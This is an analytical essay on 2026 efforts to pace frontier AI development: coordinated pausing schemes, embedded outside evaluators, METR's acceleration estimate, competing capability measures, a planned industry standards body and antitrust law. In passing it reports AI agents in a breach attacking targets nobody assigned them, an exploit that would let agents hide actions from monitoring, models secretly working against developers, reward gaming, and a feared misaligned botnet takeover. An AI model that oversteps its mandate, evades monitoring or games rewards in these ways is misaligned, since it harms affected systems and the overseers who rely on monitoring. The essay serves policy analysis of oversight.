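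A company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to promise less in it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for its legal duties in California and the European Union, and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that "go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also handles the California law in separate compliance documents. There are innocent reasons for this, since each law defines catastrophic risk in its own way. But it also lets companies keep their more ambitious promises, including the clauses about rivals, in documents that are easier to change.

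Meanwhile, the federal government has been working against state AI rules. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that set up a process for identifying which ones to challenge, and in January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force solely to challenge them, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. In June, OpenAI proposed a compromise it called "reverse federalism," in which Congress would write existing and pending state laws into a single federal framework (Khan 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A federal law would bind Google and Meta as well as the companies that volunteer, which would remove much of the reason for a clause about rivals, at least among American companies. Several bills in Congress would require independent audits, incident reports or the means to shut a model down, but none had passed by late November.

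## The 2026 proposal to slow down together

The Accord and the companies' own frameworks put conditions on how a developer works but leave it free to work as fast as it likes. An agreement on speed would ask more. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett designed one in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), three years before the heads of the companies took up the idea. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
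2. When a model fails the tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the discovery and pause related work too.
4. Researchers analyse the capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only after they have met agreed safety thresholds.

Frontier safety frameworks have no equivalent of the third step. A company that finds a danger under its own framework stops while its rivals go on, which gives it a reason not to look too hard for dangers. If everyone stops, it doesn't fall behind. But a rival whose own models are still harmless also has to stop, and it will want proof that the danger is real.

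Alaga and Schuett considered four ways of getting developers to follow the scheme: public pressure, a formal agreement among the developers, a single auditor who tests every member's models, and a law. They saw antitrust law as one of the main obstacles.

### From June to August

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on how far AI had taken over the work of building AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads Anthropic's research arm, argued that AI systems might soon design their own successors. According to Quartz (2026), they wanted developers and governments to have a way to slow or temporarily pause frontier development together. The Council on Foreign Relations thought the report arguably more important than the company's quarrels with the US government that month.

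The proposal cited Anthropic's own output as evidence. Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its systems, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier. Anthropic's offer to slow down depended on other developers joining, since in February it had dropped its promise to pause alone. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* described the offer as short on specifics.

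In mid-July Demis Hassabis proposed a watchdog that would review new models before release. He told Bloomberg that in a serious enough situation the watchdog could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers (Los Angeles Times, *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*, 2026). Days later OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and he told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

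Employees of the frontier companies published their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, including Amodei's. Willison reported 1,324 soon afterwards, including that of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

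The request was narrow, which made it easy to sign. Someone who thinks the present speed is fine can still want the ability to slow down, so the signatures are weak evidence of how many people would use it. The request still addressed the right problem, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, an agreement that nobody can check collapses unless the danger to the firms themselves is very high.

### Amodei's plan

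On 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the improvement of its models. He used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training but take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outsiders would confirm they had done so.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face breach, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He worried that in six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

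Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because models could not yet act as agents or deceive anyone in a serious way, so researchers would have had nothing useful to study during the pause. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. First, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company follows the practices it claims to, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others.

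Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of this would be legally difficult without government support, because the law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted companies to start on voluntary standards while legislators worked, and expected this to go better with evaluators already in place.

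Third, the United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's, to the extent that it can be verified. Amodei wants restrictions on China's access to advanced chips to continue in the meantime.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for a law. The law would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The last two overlap, but a company can improve its models quickly by spending more on training, with people in charge throughout, and a limit on self-improvement would not prevent that. Amodei wanted a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he did not want compliance to shield a company from lawsuits.

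### What the other companies did

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported the September essay. Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Musk replied "Dario is right", as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported. None of them announced a slower schedule.

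Altman made his promise the day the essay appeared, which fits Amodei's theory of how good practices spread. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in those practices. OpenAI also had its own obvious reason to reassure people that September.

Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In Fudenberg and Koh's main model this would be enough, because a capability is dangerous only once a firm deploys it. But holding back releases does not address Amodei's first worry, which is about models that companies use internally to build their successors. It also widens the gap between what a company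 has and what its rivals can see.

OpenAI did pause some work, alone and after its own incidents. Besides the pause that Altman described in July, it paused some training in August and its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In Alaga and Schuett's terms, OpenAI carried out the second, fourth and fifth steps, since its models failed, it stopped, and it resumed after making changes. Nobody carried out the third. An 11-day pause sets a developer back little, so OpenAI's conduct is weaker evidence of whether a company would accept a year-long slowdown, which theory suggests it would not do alone.

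### Evaluators inside the companies

| Arrangement | Evaluators | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pilot, 21 July to 11 August | One researcher each from METR and Redwood Research | Internal code, documents and some staff, with an escort on site | A broad summary, with redactions the evaluators could not disclose |
| Anthropic, announced 15 October | Six METR staff | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No veto, but narrow redactions that METR may dispute in public |
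| OpenAI, agreed 16 November | Six Apollo Research staff for four months, and teams from METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Varies by team, and for Apollo includes selected unreleased models, training data and approved staff | Two reports from Apollo, with limits on using what employees say |
| Google, Meta and xAI, under the White House Accord | An external auditor or evaluator, due by 31 December | The Accord sets no level | The Accord does not require it |

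In the OpenAI pilot, the two researchers discovered an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions out of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report and told the researchers it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this when The Straits Times published *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. An evaluator with access only to a model's public interface would have had little chance of finding such a flaw.

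Anthropic gave METR's staff laptops and office space, and encouraged employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. It is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic at first wanted more control over publication but became more flexible during the talks, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Each company still chooses its own evaluators.

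ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that OpenAI announced its four evaluators in the same week that California sued it over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Apollo is examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR is studying OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire is analysing the inner workings of models during training.

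This is less than Altman promised. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo's team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them without prior approval. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, asked people to imagine being an employee on those terms. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

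The rule about unapproved conversations seems the worst of these limits. Evaluators most need to hear from engineers who know that the company has broken a promise, and those engineers now have to assume that the company will find out if they talk. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for escalating concerns. Apollo's four months and two reports fall short of this, though OpenAI calls them a first phase.

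METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which comes close to the single auditor that Alaga and Schuett imagined. Under their proposal, a failed test at one company would stop the others. But METR's findings at Anthropic don't oblige OpenAI to do anything, and the companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to their rivals.

### How fast Anthropic was going

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR separately investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR data on training and compute, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR published its findings on 5 November.

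METR tracked Anthropic's best models using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR described progress as roughly twice as fast, and thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3.

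The estimate depends partly on models the public has never used. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, and its own estimate without the newest data had been 1.7. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If that means 80 per cent of the increase in speed, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old speed without help from AI.

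Staff mostly used the models as assistants. In informal polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive, but METR treated the estimates as very weak evidence because staff answered with little thought and a faster individual does not make the whole company equally faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index may exaggerate improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look higher by comparison. Progress could also speed up further as AI automates more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and had no confidence in that conclusion.

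Suppose a dangerous capability was two years away at the 2025 speed. At 1.9 times that speed, the central estimate, it would arrive in about 12.6 months. It would arrive in about 18 months at 1.3 times the speed and in 8 months at 3 times. On the central estimate, just returning to the 2025 speed would delay it by more than 11 months, close to the lower end of what Amodei hoped for.

Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to take much of the analysis on trust. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, and argued that publishing exactly what drove the speedup would show other developers how to go faster.

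That is a fair reason for keeping the details from the public, but a weaker one for keeping them from everyone outside the company, since a government office or a shared auditor could check METR's reasoning in confidence.

The finding also bears on Anthropic's own rules, because the company's conditional promises to delay apply to a model that has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Even if she is right, Anthropic need not delay unless its conditions about competitors are also met. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

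A rival could learn from METR's November report that Anthropic had finished training a new model in July. If training took a couple of months, roughly half a year passed between the start of training and the report. If we read Fudenberg and Koh's model as assuming that firms discount the future at 100 per cent a year, half a year is about 0.17 time units. With that lag, a pacing agreement holds at a constant hazard of 0.7 but fails at 0.6. Evaluators who work inside a company all year could shorten the lag.

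### What an agreement would limit

Limiting the pace of AI development requires a way to measure it, and developers disagree about which measure to use. Training compute is the obvious candidate, because large data centres are hard to hide and operations are easy to count. California's law, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. But Jared Kaplan disclosed on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than that, and many with far less. Together with METR's finding that compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, this suggests that a cap on compute would have missed most of what worries Amodei.

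Kaplan was replying to Pachocki, who had proposed a different measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts those tokens, and developers usually quote its logarithm, called the loss. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began solving open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the correct next token rose from about 37 per cent to 40 and then 47.

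Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50 per cent, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. Like Alaga and Schuett's scheme, his proposal has a tripwire and a condition for moving on, but its tripwire is a general measure of ability, so it could stop developers before anyone had found a particular danger.

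He acknowledged several weaknesses. Developers test on different text, so their figures can't be compared directly. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, and as models approach it, small gains will mean larger leaps in ability. The measure also leaves out whatever a model learns after pretraining, which was Kaplan's main objection. Using the same index as METR, he compared OpenAI's figures for pretraining with the models' later abilities, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* reports.

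| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable mostly because of reinforcement learning, which hardly changes the loss. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had almost the same loss while their scores rose from 130 to 140. Kaplan warned that developers would game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to aim for high scores or pursue the wrong goals.

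The proposal still has merits. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply in 2026. The loss would therefore have missed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 but caught some of the recent acceleration. OpenAI also published figures that help its competitors, a sacrifice that few other pacing proposals have required of the company making them.

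Anthropic had published three indicators of its own in September. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Claude had led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development since August and taken part in more than 90 per cent. Monitors checked over a billion decisions by Anthropic's internal agents and blocked one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. In one week of July, 6 per cent of research compute went to safety work.

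These measures are useful warning signs but would make poor limits. Somebody has to decide when Claude "led" a project, and a company close to a limit of 30 per cent could have a person sign off on a few more projects to stay under it. A company could just as easily change what it counts as safety research, and Anthropic notes that such research usually needs less compute than training a large model. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that agents behave well or that monitors miss bad actions.

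Kaplan would combine several checks: benchmarks of the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up research, outside auditors based at the company, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model internally to develop the next one. The benchmark index tracks abilities best. METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to estimate the speedup, and its estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the old speed, so it could not have told whether Anthropic was complying with a limit of twice the old speed. The waiting period looks easier to enforce, because an evaluator with access to the company's logs would only have to count days.

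### The objections

President Trump rejected the slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and Altman replied that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Amodei answers that export controls can hold China back and that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Whether China would catch up depends on how quickly capability spreads. If Trump prefers a race even to a mutual slowdown, the situation is what Oye calls Deadlock.

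The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, also criticized the essay, describing it as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and exclude the country from global governance. The plan does ask China to cooperate while the United States continues to deny it chips, so China would gain less from an agreement than its partners.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also disagreed with the call to slow down. Nvidia earns its money by selling chips to developers, so he has as much commercial interest in the question as Amodei does.

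Others suspected that Amodei's essay was marketing. Anthropic had already filed confidentially to sell shares when he published it, and warning that a product may be too powerful can make it look impressive. METR's report is evidence against this theory, because it embarrassed Amodei two weeks before the listing by showing that his company had accelerated while he called for restraint. But investors may also have liked the news that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast, so the timing is weak evidence about his motives.

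A slowdown would also suit the companies already in front. Amodei argued that a coordinated one would let developers spend time on safety work without losing their commercial advantage. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing lasts only if it is in the firms' interest, so Amodei's self-interest is no reason to doubt his sincerity. Meta and xAI would probably be less enthusiastic, since they would be agreeing to stay behind for longer.

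Some critics think Amodei asked for too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised, and wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Pachocki's limit would in effect pause any developer that reached it before the monitoring had improved.

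## The planned standards authority and antitrust law

Any agreement to pace AI development needs someone to decide what counts as safe. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing an industry standards body before Amodei published his September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It could become the closest thing American developers have to a common authority. But competitors who write rules together can use them to keep others out, which antitrust law is meant to prevent.

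### From Hassabis's proposal to the companies' plan

Demis Hassabis made the proposal in July, while he was still running Google's AI work. He left that job in August but remains chair of Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). About a month before the proposal, Washington had shown with Anthropic's Fable 5 that it could shut down a leading model overnight, and the industry wanted a more orderly process.

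TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes the body he had in mind. The US government would back it and the developers would fund it. Independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. It would test the most capable models for hacking skills, biological dangers and deception.

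At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. The rule would cover open and closed models from any country but exempt start-ups and academic systems. Hassabis expected developers to join early because being tested would show that they mattered.

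That may be optimistic. If a new model raised OpenAI's revenue of nearly $70 billion a year by 10 per cent, a 30-day delay would cost about $580 million. Running the review alongside the company's own tests would shorten the delay, but a company in a close race would still have to value the prestige highly to accept it.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan. Amodei wanted something stronger. In June he had argued for a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with legal power to block unsafe models.

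By September the government had dropped out. According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which summarises The Information's reporting, the White House had drafted an executive order for a joint public and private regulator. The work stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang publicly opposed new rules, and officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three went ahead without government oversight.

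Their working group has discussed four tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how developers should carry out the promises they have already made
- accrediting independent auditors

The last would be useful immediately, because the White House Accord requires its signatories to hire external auditors by 31 December but does not specify who qualifies. Tests before release would miss dangers that arise inside the companies, as in the Hugging Face breach, but incident reporting would at least cover such cases afterwards.

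The group was still arguing over whether SAFA should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already runs some tests, but several members doubted that it had enough resources.

For the top posts, the group considered Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg. The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano know the subject well but would have conflicts of interest. METR would presumably want accreditation from the body Barnes was advising, and Christiano would be helping to set rules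 for OpenAI.

The group also had not decided who would have to submit models. It did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA itself would write the benchmarks used to decide this.

SAFA still seems to have been only a plan in early December. Most reports expected it to launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. One news aggregator said in October that it had already launched, but this was probably a mistake. In November, OpenAI defended the limits on its outside evaluators by saying that no standards for such work existed yet. On 3 December, the Accord's signatories promised the White House minimum standards for their own internal controls, but there was no sign of a shared body to write them.

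### How the financial regulator works

Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokerage firms. Brokers pay for it, and it works in five steps.

1. A firm that wants to trade securities for the public must, with few exceptions, join FINRA. Federal law requires this, and the firm's staff must pass FINRA's exams.
2. FINRA writes rules for its members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve most of them before they take effect.
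3. FINRA's examiners inspect firms, and its computers search trading data for signs of fraud.
4. If a firm breaks the rules, FINRA can fine it, suspend it or expel it. An expelled firm can no longer deal with the public.
5. The firm can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

A broker obeys FINRA because expulsion would end its business, and it can't avoid expulsion by resigning first. Government supervision also gives brokers some protection. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the broker Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

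Even under this system, FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without finding his enormous fraud, partly because he ran it through an advisory business outside their remit. A body that looked only at AI models on their way to market could likewise miss problems elsewhere.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July | The companies' plan, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must firms take part? | Yes, by law | Voluntary at first, then a condition of deployment in the US | Undecided |
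| Can it punish them? | Fines, suspension, expulsion | A model that failed could not enter the US market, once the tests were compulsory | Not announced |
| Does a government agency supervise it? | Yes, the SEC | Government backing and seats on the board | No |

SAFA would thus start with none of the three features that make FINRA effective. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) also notes that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. SAFA would be more like the record-keeping judge in Milgrom and colleagues' model. Losing a certificate would penalize a developer only if customers cared enough to leave, and few left after the incidents of 2026.

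Congress could supply the missing features by requiring developers to join SAFA and putting it under an agency. Until then, the founders would have to rely on agreements among themselves, which antitrust law limits.

### What competitors may agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Read literally, the ban would cover almost any contract, so courts divide agreements between competitors into two groups.

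Courts condemn some agreements between competitors without considering any justification, a rule lawyers call per se illegality. If two bakers agree on the price of bread, it makes no difference that the price is fair or that they give the profit to charity. Courts usually treat agreements to limit output or divide up customers the same way.

Courts weigh most other agreements under the rule of reason. If the bakers share a laboratory that tests flour, a plaintiff must first show that this harms competition. The bakers can then point to benefits, such as safer bread, and the plaintiff can try to show that they could have achieved those benefits in a less harmful way.

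The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce antitrust law, but so do state attorneys general and private plaintiffs, who can collect three times their losses. A company can therefore satisfy both federal agencies and still face years in court.

**Sharing test results.** Suppose OpenAI tells Google that a certain phrasing gets past its safeguards on biological weapons. Both models become safer, and Google learns nothing about OpenAI's prices or plans. A court would weigh the safety benefit against any harm to competition and very probably allow the exchange. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks that testing each other's models and sharing incident reports are unlikely to raise serious concerns. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission gave similar reassurance about sharing information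 on cyber threats.

Sharing information about unreleased models is riskier. If Google knew what OpenAI's next model could do and when it would appear, the two could coordinate their releases without making a deal. But rivals need this kind of information to check compliance with a pacing agreement. An outside evaluator could solve much of the problem by keeping the details confidential and telling rivals only whether the company has complied.

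**A common safety standard.** Courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition too. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees this treatment to organisations that develop standards. It also limits damages to actual losses if the organisation notifies the government. But the guarantee covers only the organisation, not the companies that take part in it. To qualify, the organisation must be open, balance different interests and allow appeals. A body run by three companies might not meet these requirements.

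The content of the standard also matters. A rule that models must refuse to help build a nerve agent sets a minimum quality, while a rule that nobody may release a more capable model before June limits output. Felstead points out that the Act's protection for joint ventures excludes agreements that limit output.

**A joint pause.** This carries the most risk of the forms of safety cooperation that Felstead examines. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, applies the law to the versions of Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme:

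- If each developer decides alone to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If developers sign a contract to stop together, a court could condemn it outright as a limit on output.
- If each signs separately with one auditor, whose findings at one company stop the others, they have a better argument that a court should weigh the scheme, but it still works like a joint restraint.
- If a law orders them to stop, they are obeying it and not conspiring.

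The features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, are also evidence of an agreement. Felstead sees no easy way around this. Even if a court agreed to weigh a pause's benefits against its harms, it might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's defense of its ban on competitive bidding. The association had argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

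Felstead suggests that judges might be more lenient with AI developers because the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who aren't party to any sale. The distinction seems a little weak, since collapsing buildings also kill people who never hired the engineer.

A slowdown in which each company watches the others and adjusts carries less antitrust risk, because courts do not treat that behavior alone as conspiracy. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium behave this way, so they need good public information about each other but no contract. Companies would still have to be careful about announcing their conditions for slowing down, because a plaintiff could describe one company's announcement as an offer and another's as an acceptance.

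**Boycotting firms that refuse testing.** SAFA's members might want to punish a developer that refused testing, for example by agreeing not to sell it cloud computing. Each member may normally choose its own customers, as Anthropic did when it cut off Windsurf, but antitrust law is stricter about joint refusals. The Supreme Court said in 1985 that it would condemn a boycott outright where the group had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. Google, Amazon and Microsoft dominate the cloud market, so a boycott by them would carry a serious legal risk.

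Good intentions might not protect SAFA under antitrust law either. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers that had boycotted shops selling copies of its members' designs, and objected that the guild was acting as "an extra-governmental agency". In 1963 it held the New York Stock Exchange, a financial self-regulator, liable for making its members cut their telephone links to two outside brokers without telling the brokers why. No government agency had the power to review the exchange's decision, and none would review SAFA's.

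SAFA could lawfully publish who had passed its tests and let each customer decide whom to buy from, but its strongest lawful penalty would then be damage to a developer's reputation.

### Whether the companies need a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver. He cited airlines, which have long cooperated on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

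Amodei and Lehane were probably talking about different things. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes Amodei's request as covering talks on joint limits to the pace of development. The talks Lehane described seemed to concern safety cooperation, not a slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. On Felstead's analysis, Lehane is right that talks on safety cooperation are mostly lawful, and Amodei has good reason to want protection for talks on joint limits. Similarly, airlines share reports of near misses, but they would face antitrust problems if they agreed to fly less.

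FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of the request and suspected the companies of trying to shield their business from competition. His Democratic predecessor, Lina Khan, also opposed special treatment. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, thought existing law could accommodate safety work but offered to meet with any developer who had a concern. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October the companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown.

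The Justice Department has considered issuing guidance on AI safety. The federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026, but had published no replacement by July, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about AI. Most opposed an antitrust exemption and wanted guidance instead, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

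Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether it currently intends to sue over a proposed arrangement. SAFA's founders could describe their membership rules and ask for one. But the department may decline to answer, and a favourable letter does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

On 18 September, four consumers brought a class action in California accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company is now called, of agreeing to slow down competing products. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint contains no leaked documents and does not call the safety worries fake. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal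 risk, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows intent.

The plaintiffs have to show that an agreement existed and that it hurt them, which looks hard because none of the four companies announced a slower schedule after the essay, and METR found in November that Anthropic had been speeding up. The suit may still discourage cooperation, because companies' lawyers will notice that the plaintiffs are using a request for permission as evidence against the company that made it.

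Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrower exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data from them. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators wanted it in the annual defence bill. Even if the exemption becomes law, it will mostly protect cooperation that is already fairly safe under antitrust law. A joint pause would still need a separate law.

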